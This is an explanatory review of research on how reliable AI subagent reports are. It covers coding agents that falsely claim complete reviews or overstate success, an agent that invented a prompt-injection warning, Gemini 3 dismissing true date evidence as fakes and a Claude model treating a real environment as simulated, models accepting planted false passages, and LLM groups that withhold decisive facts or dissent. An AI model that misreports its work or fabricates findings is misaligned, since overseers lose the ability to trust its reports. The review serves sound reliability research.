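Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. So if one subagent warns of a flaw and another says it read everything and found nothing, the second report is fairly weak evidence against the warning.

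When agents misreport their own work, they usually overstate their success. Of the unfaithful claims catalogued in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% were overstatements. One agent reported "All changes are in place" after adding a drop-down menu to one part of a web page, while other parts still used the old text boxes. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests how well coding agents build other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the record, and all nine had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it, though with so few cases the true error rate for such admissions could still be as high as 13%. Agents can also report bad results that didn't happen. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, but its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one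 of them.

### How a subagent's inference becomes a stated fact

A false report can also start as a reasonable guess. In an example from Dejan AI's *Cascading Hallucination*, a model with web search told a user that a marketing method relied on research by the user's company. When the user questioned this, the model replied, "I inferred it." A search summary had linked the user to related research, and the model had guessed that the method relied on that research. This conversation had no orchestrator, but an orchestrator given the model's original claim could not have told which part came from a source.

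The wording of a report seldom helps to distinguish true reports from false ones. Among 5,111 responses, Sethi and colleagues found only one that gave a value and warned that it might be unreliable. Orchestrators may not check the reports either. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In a second experiment, they required six models to delegate much of the file review and combine the findings. The agents opened more of the files, but still claimed the review was complete in 50.3% of the runs where it was not.

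In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to errors as one model rewrites another's answer. They ran 500 chains, half with two models and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The first model answered a prompt. Each later model saw the prompt and all earlier answers and wrote a new version. The researchers split the answers into single claims, scored each from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported), and followed the claims from one answer to the next.

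Despite the paper's title, errors usually shrank. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 in the first answer to 0.272 in the last. At each step, the next model on average corrected 35.2% of the claims, weakened 19.4%, preserved 21.3% as errors and made 7.3% worse.

Part of this improvement probably comes from which model wrote last. The published averages for each model match those for each position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main runs and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote third. LLaMA-3-70B had the lowest error score. In separate chains that ended with GPT-5.3, the final scores were 0.326 and 0.338, compared with an average of 0.418 when GPT-5.3 wrote first. So rewriting seems to reduce errors, but by less than the main result suggests.

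These later models had learned about photosynthesis in training and could compare each claim with what they knew. An orchestrator has no such knowledge of a file that only its subagent has read, so it can judge a claim only by how plausible it seems. It is therefore likely to accept a plausible invention, and it may "correct" a surprising but true claim into something more ordinary. The chains show a mild form of this problem. Later models deleted 11.4% of the claims and spoiled or needlessly removed another 3.8% that had been factual, and in the three-model chains factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

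### Invented market data and unjustified predictions

False details can also push a model into a decision that even true details would not justify. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, tested this on 12 models, with the details in the prompt and no subagents. Each model played an analyst whose client asked whether the price of an asset would be higher in a few weeks, which is close to a coin toss. The model could give a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody could know. Aggarwal varied the panel of market data that came with the question:

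| Panel shown with the question | How often the models made a prediction |
|---|---|
| Short panel of real data | 24.5% |
| Full panel of real data | 37.6% |
| Full panel, with six indicators from the wrong date | 38.3% |
| Full panel, with all market data from the wrong date | 36.8% |

Aggarwal's summary describes the 24.5% baseline as having no panel, but the methods section describes a short one.

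The models could not have detected the false figures, which came from the same asset and were consistent with one another. Their mistake was to treat any full panel as grounds for a prediction. In a related test on 40 stock-market cases, their predictions from a full panel of real data were less accurate than answering "50%" every time.

The models differed widely from these averages. Four of the 12 never made a prediction, although one of these mostly gave unreadable answers, and three almost always did. Most of the increase came from three Claude models, which made a prediction 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% of the time with either the real or the wholly invented full panel. An orchestrator built on such a model might become more willing to act when a subagent sends a detailed table, even if the table is irrelevant to the question. Telling the model to decide first whether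 anyone could know the answer may be a partial remedy. When Aggarwal did this in the stock-market test, the rate of predictions fell from 54.0% to 10.2%.

### Why a general error rate can mislead

Suppose a subagent sends an orchestrator a warning like Huber's. As in the password example, how much the orchestrator should believe it depends mainly on how often the subagent raises a false alarm on a clean file. The 14.1% that Sethi and colleagues measured is the wrong figure to use for this rate, because it covers any false value or excuse after a failed tool call.

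Suppose one file in 10,000 contains an injection and the subagent reports 90% of them. With a false-alarm rate of 14.1%, a warning would have a 0.06% chance of being true. If the subagent instead invents an injection in one clean file in 10,000, the chance is 47%. These numbers are illustrative, but an orchestrator that used the general false-alarm rate could easily dismiss a warning that was about as likely to be true as false. None of the studies above measured how often subagents invent injections in clean files.

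For other claims, a general error rate can make a subagent look too reliable. An agent could be right about nearly everything it found in a set of files and still be wrong about having read them all. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. Even if every agent that had opened all the files said so, more than half of those claims were false.

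When a model fills a gap with the result it expected, that result usually looks ordinary, so a surprising report is less likely to be this kind of invention. The exception is a surprise that the subagent's instructions or training suggested, as when it was sent to look for passwords. Prompt injections are rare in real inboxes, but developers often warn agents about them. After such a warning, a report of an injection deserves more doubt than a report of an empty backup that nobody had mentioned.

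Specific details are less reliable evidence that a report is true than they seem. Huber's agent quoted an exact command. The invented email named one of its owner's real projects, which the agent could have found elsewhere in its context. A detail is better evidence when the subagent could have learned it only from the file and the orchestrator can check it there.

The orchestrator should look at the original input, because a subagent's evidence can be fabricated too. If an orchestrator had asked the email agent for proof, the agent could have shown it the output of a real decoding command, with the attack in it, even though the email contained only a conference registration.

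## Gemini 3 and the true reports of the date it rejected

Huber's agent reported an attack that had not happened. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 made the opposite mistake and rejected true reports of the date. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, was trying the model the day before its release. He told it that the date was November 17, 2025, but it insisted that the year was still 2024 and accused him of trying to trick it.

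TechCrunch covered the exchange in an article that BusinessGhana reprinted. Karpathy showed Gemini news articles, images and Google search results. Gemini replied that he was uploading AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in the images. He eventually realized he had forgotten to turn on the model's Google Search tool. With the tool on, Gemini looked up the headlines, including one about the delay of the game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and found that they were true. "My internal clock was wrong," it wrote, and apologized for "gaslighting" him.

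This account comes from Karpathy's own thread on X, and he did not respond when TechCrunch asked for further comment. He thought Google might have given him an earlier version of the model with an out-of-date system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Still, it is an unusually clear case of a model dismissing true reports, because the evidence was in Gemini's context window and Gemini's replies called it fake.

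The search results that Karpathy supplied and the ones that Gemini later fetched probably described many of the same events, but they reached the model in different ways.

### A newsletter read as fiction

*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a LessWrong post by Alice Blair, describes what happened when Blair asked the released model to edit a piece for a nonfiction newsletter Blair writes about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025, which Gemini took to be in the future, and the piece discussed GPT-5, which Gemini took to be an invented model. In the lightly summarized reasoning that Google shows users, Gemini decided to "treat this as a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It then edited the text for flow and consistency within "this imagined future", but the edits gave no hint that it considered the piece fiction.

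Since the date came from the system prompt, Gemini's disbelief cannot have been only distrust of a user. Access to recent news did not always end the disbelief. In another chat, Blair asked Gemini to find recent news stories and then asked whether it was in an evaluation, and Gemini denied in its reasoning that Gemini 3 existed. In February 2026, users still saw Gemini 3 mistake genuine search results for satire or simulation, although it usually reached a reasonable answer in the end.

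Karpathy could tell that Gemini disbelieved him because it argued. When a model plays along instead, someone who reads only the final answer gets no such warning. This does little harm if the model is editing a newsletter, but it could do much more if the model is deciding whether a newly announced security flaw needs an urgent fix.

### How a training cutoff makes true news look improbable

A model's training cutoff is the date when its training data ends. Gemini 3's pre-training data ran only through 2024, according to the BusinessGhana article. The data probably also has little coverage of the last months before the cutoff, because people keep writing about events for years after they happen.

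After the training data cutoff, the developer spends months on further training and testing, and people then use the model for perhaps a year or more. If nothing in the conversation shows the date, the model may assume it is still in the latest period that its data describes well. Any report of a later event then conflicts with its estimate of the date. A product released after the cutoff looks invented because the model has never come across its name.

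The error is to treat the end of the training data as the present. People can use a model only after its developer has trained it, so every conversation with a user takes place after the cutoff, usually many months after. A model that took this into account would expect a user's news to include unfamiliar products and officeholders. Any particular headline would still be improbable beforehand, as any winning lottery number is, but that is little reason to doubt a report of it.

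### Why more evidence did not help

Gemini's mistaken estimate of the date only partly explains why it rejected Karpathy's articles, since several news articles from late 2025 should be strong evidence that it is late 2025. Gemini also suspected that someone was using the articles to trick it. This suspicion has some basis, because developers put models through many invented scenarios and users do try to fool them.

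Some made-up numbers show what such a suspicion does to the evidence. Suppose a model starts with these beliefs:

- There is a 94% chance that this is an ordinary conversation in 2024.
- There is a 5% chance that this is a test or trick with a false date.
- There is a 1% chance that it really is late 2025.

The user now shows the model an article dated November 2025. This would hardly ever happen in an ordinary conversation in 2024, so the model can drop that possibility. Suppose the article is equally likely whether the user is tricking the model or it really is 2025. The ratio between these two possibilities stays at five to one, so the chance of a trick is now 83% and the chance that it really is 2025 is 17%. The true evidence has made the model more confident that it is 2025, but also far more confident that someone is deceiving it.

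Further articles don't change the odds if a person who forged one would certainly forge the rest. The model needs evidence that would be hard to fake. If a trickster could control the model's own search tool in only one case in 100, a search that confirms the date changes the odds from five to one in favour of a trick to 20 to one against, which raises the chance that it really is 2025 to 95%. This fits the way Gemini changed its mind.

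Correcting the initial estimate of the date works about as well. A model that starts out 90% confident that it is late 2025, and gives the same 5% chance to a trick, becomes 95% confident of the date after the first article, without searching.

The reasoning text that Blair quotes shows that Gemini treated November 2025 as the future and true material as fiction. The cause is a matter of conjecture. Blair found that Gemini 3 could reliably reproduce the canary string of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Test designers put these unique markers in their files so that developers can keep the files out of training data. Blair infers that Google probably trained Gemini on a broad set of benchmark data, which might have taught it to mistake real situations for tests. But the string also appears on web pages that discuss it, so Gemini could have learned it there. Even if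 Google did train Gemini on benchmarks, this would not prove that the training caused the suspicion. Training a model to resist prompt injections could also make it doubt strange claims in what it reads.

Anthropic measured a similar pattern in Claude Mythos 5. The model's instructions for a cybersecurity exercise said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access to the real internet. Anthropic later showed each tool output from the session, on its own, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the session itself, the model clearly recognized signs of the real internet in its reasoning at only about 1% of steps. At 72% of steps it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and at 27% it did not address the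 question.

The 79% and the 1% are not quite comparable, because the copies were answering a direct question, while the original model commented only when the subject came up in its reasoning. The original had also read instructions that described a simulation, which justified some doubt. Even so, when the original took a view, it called the evidence simulated more than 60 times as often as real.

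Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing its task, and found less of this bias in the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That explanation fits Gemini less well, because Karpathy had given it no task that depended on the year being 2024.

### Whether models reject news from after their cutoff

If ignorance of recent events were enough to cause disbelief, models would reject most news from after their cutoff. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested six models on 1,802 questions about events between November 2024 and April 2026, all after the models' cutoffs. Without any help, the models answered between 1.3% and 10.0% correctly.

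Each model then answered the same questions again, each accompanied by a short passage written like a news story. One version supported the right answer, and another supported a plausible wrong answer that the researchers had planted. The ordinary prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect and asked for the answer the model believed. A second prompt, called Verify, told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, to base its decision mainly on the passage, and to decline to answer if the passage failed the check.

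| Model | Right answer from a true passage, ordinary prompt | Right answer from a true passage, Verify | Planted answer from a false passage, ordinary prompt | Planted answer from a false passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 78.0% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 86.6% | 82.4% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| o4-mini | 86.2% | 83.7% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.7% | 63.4% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
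| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.0% | 62.5% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 56.0% | 71.6% | 60.9% |

With the ordinary prompt, the models took the right answer from most of the true passages, so not knowing about an event did not by itself make them reject news of it. But they accepted the false passages about as readily, which suggests they could not tell the two apart. They were harder to mislead about events from before their cutoffs, where they often knew the answer. For those events, GPT-5.1 adopted only 42.7% of the planted answers.

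Verify made three of the models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, less likely to accept a false passage, but in each it reduced right answers from true passages by more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped giving 247 of the planted answers, but it also declined to give 290 answers it had previously got right.

The models had nothing to check the passages against, so they could judge only whether a passage was relevant and consistent. If a developer tells an orchestrator to verify its subagents' reports but gives it no access to the sources, the orchestrator may well likewise pass on fewer false reports but withhold an even larger number of true ones.

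Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that warned the model that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told it to trust its own knowledge in any conflict. For events before the cutoff, the prompt reduced the number of planted answers and changed accuracy on true passages by at most one percentage point. They tested it on later events only with o4-mini, whose accuracy on true passages fell by 2.5 points. The prompt would probably do more harm when a fact, such as who holds an office, has changed since the cutoff, because the model then has a confident but outdated answer. Gemini's replies to Karpathy were much like what this prompt asks for, because Gemini trusted its own knowledge over what he told it.

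The test scores only the final answer, so a model that treated a passage as fiction, as Gemini did with Blair's newsletter, would still get credit for repeating the answer in it. The newest model tested, GPT-5.1, dates from November 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 treat such news.

Other experiments suggest that models are more often too trusting of documents than too suspicious. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) planted a false article at the top of the search results and left the true articles available below it. In one representative run, GPT-4o read the planted article, stopped searching and gave its false figure with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

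The EchoNet benchmark tested how nine open-weight models handle conflicts between sources and between a model's memory and its search results. According to Daily News' *EchoNet Benchmark Tests 9 Open LLMs on Spotting Misinformation in Agentic Search*, the models easily spotted a single false page, but their average accuracy fell by 22 points when one true source was surrounded by several fake pages making the same claim. GLM 5.2 and Qwen3.8 never fell for the fake pages.

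Together, these results make it unlikely that a training cutoff alone explains what Gemini did. Gemini also held firmly to a wrong date and readily explained away anything that contradicted it.

### Searching for confirmation

A model can also fail to use a true document without calling it false. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) examined how agents search when answering BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that usually require many web searches. The study used a version with a fixed library of documents, so the researchers knew which ones supported the right answer. When an agent retrieved one of these, they checked whether its evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. For the four models reported, the evidence appeared between 24.7% and 32.2% of the time. More than half of the search queries came from ideas that first appeared in the model's own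 reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved.

An agent that ignores a document may have overlooked the relevant line rather than disbelieved it. *The Library Theorem* (2026) describes a simpler failure in a model that had to look up entries in an encyclopedia. In one version of the task, most runs never opened a page of entries, and the model generated plausible answers from memory.

Fan and colleagues then removed every document that supported the right answer. With no search tool, the six models they tested had answered 26.1% of the questions on average, counting a question as answered if any of four attempts was right. When the models could search the remaining documents, the average fell to 6.2%. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents mostly use search to confirm their guesses and go wrong when they find no confirmation. But the result also means that agents abandoned correct answers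 after reading unhelpful documents, which is a different error from Gemini's refusal to give up a wrong answer despite good documents. Some loss of confidence is also reasonable when a long search finds no support.

For their own benchmark, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 questions that depend on obscure facts published in the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 41.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.0%. Each model scored 27 to 29 points lower than it did on BrowseComp. People solved about 30% of the questions in each set, so the new questions do not seem harder to research.

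The lower scores suggest that the models had been relying on memory, but not that they disbelieved what they found. If anything, Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is reassuring, because a model that rejected all news from after its cutoff could not have answered 40% of these questions.

Gemini's response to Karpathy's images looks like a search for confirmation. It looked for signs of forgery, and almost any image contains some detail that could pass for one. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) measured the tendency to seek confirmation with a puzzle from a 1960 psychology experiment. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and proposes three more numbers to find out whether they also fit. In the original, the numbers were 2, 4 and 6, and the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A player who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and tries 8,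 10 and 12 hears "yes" and learns very little. Trying 1, 2 and 3 would also get a "yes", but it would show that the guess was wrong.

Jhaveri and colleagues tested eleven setups in games of up to 45 turns. Some setups used the same model with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. The setups found the rule in 6% to 73% of games. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B proposed numbers that didn't fit its own guess about the rule only about one time in eight. A prompt telling it to construct opposites of its previous example raised that to about one time in three, and its success rate rose from 41% to 61%. Across the six setups with reasoning, this prompt and a similar one raised average success from 42% to 56%.

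The prompts were less reliable without reasoning, and the second one cut Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 10%. Seeking confirmation is not always a mistake, because numbers that fit the guess can prove it wrong if the true rule is narrower than the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, where this seldom happens.

In Karpathy's conversation, the equivalent of trying 1, 2 and 3 would have been for Gemini to ask what it should expect to see if it really were November 2025, and then look for it. Gemini couldn't look without a search tool, but it could have told Karpathy that it was unable to confirm the date and asked him to turn search on.

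### A subagent that reads today's news

Karpathy was a human user, so his experience does not show how Gemini would have treated the same news from a subagent. But an orchestrator would probably have part of the same problem. Suppose an orchestrator with no search tool sends a subagent to read today's news, and both run on the same model. The subagent fetches the pages itself, as Gemini eventually did, and accepts the date. The orchestrator receives only the subagent's text, so it is in the same position as Gemini when Karpathy supplied the articles. It could then reject news that the same model had accepted as a subagent.

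The results for Claude Mythos 5 suggest a similar split. Copies that saw one output at a time interpreted the evidence very differently from the model that was far into a long task. In a multi-agent system, the orchestrator usually has the long history.

A subagent with the same training cutoff as the orchestrator may also mistake a true story for satire or a test, and then leave it out of its report or describe it as fictional.

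An orchestrator has less reason to suspect a joke from a subagent than from an unknown user, although a subagent can pass on a prompt injection or invent a page. But Karpathy kept arguing, tried several kinds of evidence and finally worked out that the search tool was off, while a subagent normally sends one report and stops. If the orchestrator dismisses that report, perhaps nobody will look for the missing tool.

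Developers can put the current date in an orchestrator's instructions, but this was not enough when Gemini read Blair's newsletter. It may help more to tell the model that its training data ended many months ago and to expect unfamiliar names and events. Giving the orchestrator its own search tool would help most, if it searches before deciding that a report is false. An orchestrator without one can still pass the news on to the user, with the subagent's sources and a note that it could not confirm them.

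## Group decisions in which one agent holds the deciding fact

Gemini rejected the news because it conflicted with its expectations. In a system with several agents, a true report may also conflict with the opinions of the other agents, who can all agree on a wrong answer when only one agent has the deciding fact in its context window. Psychologists have studied this problem in human groups since the 1980s with a task called the hidden profile, in which the facts that everyone shares favour the wrong option and facts held by single members reveal the right one.

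### How shared facts produce a wrong consensus

Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates, Ana and Ben. All four read a briefing that lists one strength of Ana's and three of Ben's. Each agent has also spoken to a different former employer of Ana's and learned of one more strength. Every strength counts equally.

| Facts | Strengths of Ana | Strengths of Ben |
|---|---|---|
| In the shared briefing | 1 | 3 |
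| Known to one agent only | 1 per agent | 0 |
| Visible to any one agent before discussion | 2 | 3 |
| Known to the group as a whole | 5 | 3 |

Before they talk, all four agents prefer Ben. Their agreement is weak evidence because their opinions rest on the same three facts. Three of the agents have to mention what they learned before all four can see that Ana is stronger.

In a simpler case, one agent learns that Ben has lost the licence the job requires. The agent then needs to mention this only once, if the others believe it. Most experiments spread the deciding facts over several members, as in the table, so they test both whether a group can combine its members' facts and whether it listens to a single member.

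In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points and the other two had four each. Some groups received full descriptions. In the other groups, the four students had every fact between them, but each saw only two of the best candidate's eight good points and all four of that candidate's bad ones.

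Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose the best candidate, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with unshared facts. Discussion did not help the groups with unshared facts, even though the researchers had told the students that others might have information they lacked. The share of students who preferred the best candidate fell from 25% before the discussion to 20% after it in one version, and from 21% to 17% in another. All seven of these groups that chose the best candidate had started with at least two members who already preferred that candidate, so no lone supporter persuaded a group.

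Simple arithmetic accounts for part of this. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact only one knows. Stasser and Titus also argued that people mostly recall and bring up facts that support their current preference. After the discussions, students in the groups with unshared facts remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand, but not significantly more of the bad points that others could have told them about. Groups also tend to repeat shared arguments more than unshared ones (*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*).

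A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, confirmed the effect. It found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the facts. Conflicting interests do not seem to be the main reason. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, the experimenters gave all members the same preferences and paid them for good decisions, but most groups still chose the worse option.

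### Groups of language models on the same task

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark for language models based on the hidden profile. The researchers wrote three of its 65 tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 solved it at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when given only the shared facts and one agent's private facts.

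In one task, four community leaders have to evacuate a village over a bridge, through a tunnel or up a hill. The shared facts make the hill look worst, because a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel.

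Li and colleagues tested 15 models, with every agent in a group running on the same one. After discussion, the agents' answers were right 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%, and one small model, GPT-5-Nano, gained nothing from discussion. On three of the tasks, human groups of four scored 38.5% after a 15-minute chat, while people with all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% in groups and 73.3% with all the facts.

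These figures don't measure how often groups of agents go wrong in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks on which the agents would start out wrong. The standard prompt also told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences and didn't mention that other agents might have different information.

To find out where the groups failed, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways on 18 of the tasks:

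| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Ordinary discussion, with an extra agent summarizing each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of facts and objections, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals all its facts in its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the third version, each agent shared one or two relevant facts per round and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. The gains may be somewhat exaggerated for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which scored 55.0% in ordinary discussion across all 65 tasks.

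Li and colleagues conclude from the last row that agents can combine facts once they have them, and that the failure is in getting them shared. Asking agents to share facts helped less than forcing them to. On three tasks, a prompt to share all information raised GPT-4.1's score to only 46.7%.

The summaries complicate this conclusion. The extra agent could only repeat what others had already disclosed, yet it raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's score from 17.3% to 71.3%. Either the summaries encouraged agents to disclose more, or agents had already shared many of the facts and the group had failed to use them.

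Larger groups did worse. With GPT-4.1, groups of three scored 51.4% and groups of seven scored 2.3%, although the decline was not steady and most group sizes had only five to seven tasks. Some decline is expected when a task needs every private fact. If each agent has an 80% chance of mentioning its fact, all the facts will be mentioned 51% of the time with three agents and 21% with seven.

A newer model did much better in a similar test. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four Claude agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment or buying property, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority about 85% of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5, and between 17% and 36% of the time in groups of the other models. A single agent with every fact was right nearly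 100% of the time.

Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option at least three votes 31% of the time. Most discussions among the weaker models therefore did little or nothing to overcome the misleading facts. Mythos 5 largely overcame the problem without a special procedure, and Anthropic reports that performance rises with general ability. In HiddenBench, by contrast, neither a model's size nor its accuracy when given all the facts reliably predicted how well its groups did. The two studies used different tasks and models, so their findings do not directly contradict each other.

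### Facts that agents do not mention and facts that others do not use

A group can fail because the agent that holds a fact never mentions it, or mentions it once and drops it when the others disagree. It can also fail because the others hear the fact but doubt it or don't see why it matters. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch's *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* similarly distinguishes bias in what a group discusses from bias in how it processes what it hears.

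In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three people had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They talked more about what they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

For language models, a simple product helps to separate the causes. If a group almost never finds the right answer without the deciding evidence, its accuracy is roughly:

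**how often the evidence comes out × how often the group is right once it has**

A group will be right 20% of the time if it shares the deciding evidence 20% of the time and always uses it, or if it always shares the evidence and uses it 20% of the time. Anthropic's scores of 17% to 36% are consistent with either problem. Anthropic says that success requires agents both to recognize that their private information is pivotal and to trust what the others report, but the votes alone do not show which of these failed. The score for Mythos 5 is more informative because, if a score is the rate of sharing multiplied by the rate of use, both of its rates must be at least 85%.

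Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*. Their main task is a hiring panel of five agents, much like the one choosing between Ana and Ben. In each of three rounds, an agent publishes a recommendation and may reveal one of its private notes. In a separate query, the researchers ask the agent for its own answer and tell it that the panel won't see this answer.

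They tested nine models. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of those they describe in detail, brought out enough evidence more often than the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but was less likely to use it. The reasoning models used evidence well once it was shared, but they tended to reveal notes that supported their own choice and withhold notes that pointed to the right answer. GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion than the reasoning models did, although it is weaker on its own. Groups can therefore fail because agents don't share evidence or because they don't use it, and which cause matters more depends on the model.

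The private answers address a different question, which is whether agents keep quiet about disagreement. Mansuri and colleagues describe a team in which most members are wrong and a few are right, using three rates:

- **c** is how often an agent whose own answer differs from the majority's publicly gives the majority's answer instead.
- **a** is how often an agent that does so also switches to the majority's answer in private.
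- **γ** is the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents from wrong answers to right ones.

When the correct minority is very small, it loses members at a rate of c × a, as agents go along with the majority and then adopt its answer. It gains them at a rate of (1 − c) × γ, because only dissent that agents express can change anyone's mind. The minority therefore grows only if:

**c < γ / (γ + a)**

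In one of the paper's illustrations, γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, so discussion can rescue the team if agents withhold their dissent less than 55% of the time. If a were 0.9, the limit would fall to 40%. The more readily agents adopt the majority's answer, the more often they need to speak up for the team to recover.

In the experiments, discussion helped less as withholding rose relative to this limit. This pattern appeared on the hiring task, on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses, but was unclear on a set of questions that required several documents. Agents withheld less after reading in their instructions that "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement", and more after reading that the team valued cohesion.

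Mansuri and colleagues then controlled the agents' public answers in four models. When the harness replaced each agent's public answer with the majority's, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared. When it published each agent's private answer instead, only GPT-4o-mini improved. The other three models' public answers already matched their private ones, so there was no hidden dissent to reveal.

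An agent counts as "withholding" whenever it held a different private answer in the previous round and now publicly gives the majority's, even if it changed its mind in between. In most such rounds with reasoning models, the agent had changed its mind, since its current private answer and the evidence on display both favoured the majority. Most of these agents had been persuaded by misleading evidence, and few were hiding an opinion.

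The private answers also depend on how the researchers ask for them. The same behaviour looked more often like hidden dissent when an agent gave its public and private answers in a single reply, and more often like a change of mind when it was asked for them separately. Mansuri and colleagues do not claim that a private answer reveals what a model believes. Private answers can therefore show that an agent answers differently to different audiences, but they cannot fully distinguish an agent that gave in from one that the others convinced. The record of which notes each agent revealed is firmer evidence because it does not depend on what the agent says about itself.

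### A controller that asks for missing evidence

A harness can also manage the discussion. In Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, a controller decides what kind of contribution a group needs next and which agent should make it. It never answers the question itself. After every message, each agent reports how likely it considers each option, and the controller calculates six measures:

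- how uncertain the group is on average
- how much the agents disagree
- how far the last message repeated earlier ones
- how much new and relevant evidence the last message added
- how long the discussion has become
- whether the group has become confident too early

The last measure is above zero when the group's average belief in one option exceeds 70% early in the discussion and the latest message added little new evidence. It equals that belief multiplied by one minus the message's score for new evidence. Suppose the four agents on the hiring panel give Ben an average of 80%, and the latest message mostly repeated the briefing and scored 0.1 for new evidence. The measure is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

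The controller can respond with four kinds of request. It can ask the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's to give evidence against the leading option or to explain a disagreement. It can also ask the agent that has spoken least, which is the most likely to have unshared facts, for a new fact or a short piece of relevant evidence.

Babu and colleagues tried several ways of choosing among these actions. The version with fixed rules allows a vote only after a minimum number of rounds, and only if one option has a strong lead, disagreement is low and the measure of early confidence is zero. In other versions, a language model decides when to stop, or the discussion ends at a set limit or when it meets another fixed condition.

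On HiddenBench, the rule-based controller raised average accuracy across 12 models to 83%, from 26% when the agents took turns. Its accuracy was also 13 percentage points higher, on average, than that of agents that had all the facts from the start and did not discuss them. Some of the models were small and made poor use of a long list of facts, so it may have helped them to receive the facts in stages. On a second set of tasks about group travel, the same controller scored 65%, compared with 50% for taking turns.

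The controller's choices probably explain only part of the improvement. In all four kinds of request, the controller asks the speaker for evidence, and the agents are instructed to share relevant facts, an instruction missing from the standard HiddenBench prompt. In HiddenBench, the simple exchange of facts and objections raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 80.0% without a controller. When Babu and colleagues removed one kind of request at a time, average accuracy fell by at most 4.6 points. Choosing the speaker by the controller's rules was only slightly better than taking turns on one measure, and marginally worse on another.

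The evidence on when to stop a discussion is mixed. In one test, the harness picked at random from the actions the controller considered acceptable. Two versions that ran for nearly ten rounds were right 82.75% of the time. The rule-based version stopped after about three rounds and was right 64.5% of the time, while a version in which a language model could call a vote stopped after about five and was right 63% of the time. This suggests that stopping early lowers accuracy, although the versions also differed in other ways. In the main HiddenBench results, letting the language model call a vote made no difference to accuracy on average, and on the travel tasks it raised accuracy from 62% to 67%.

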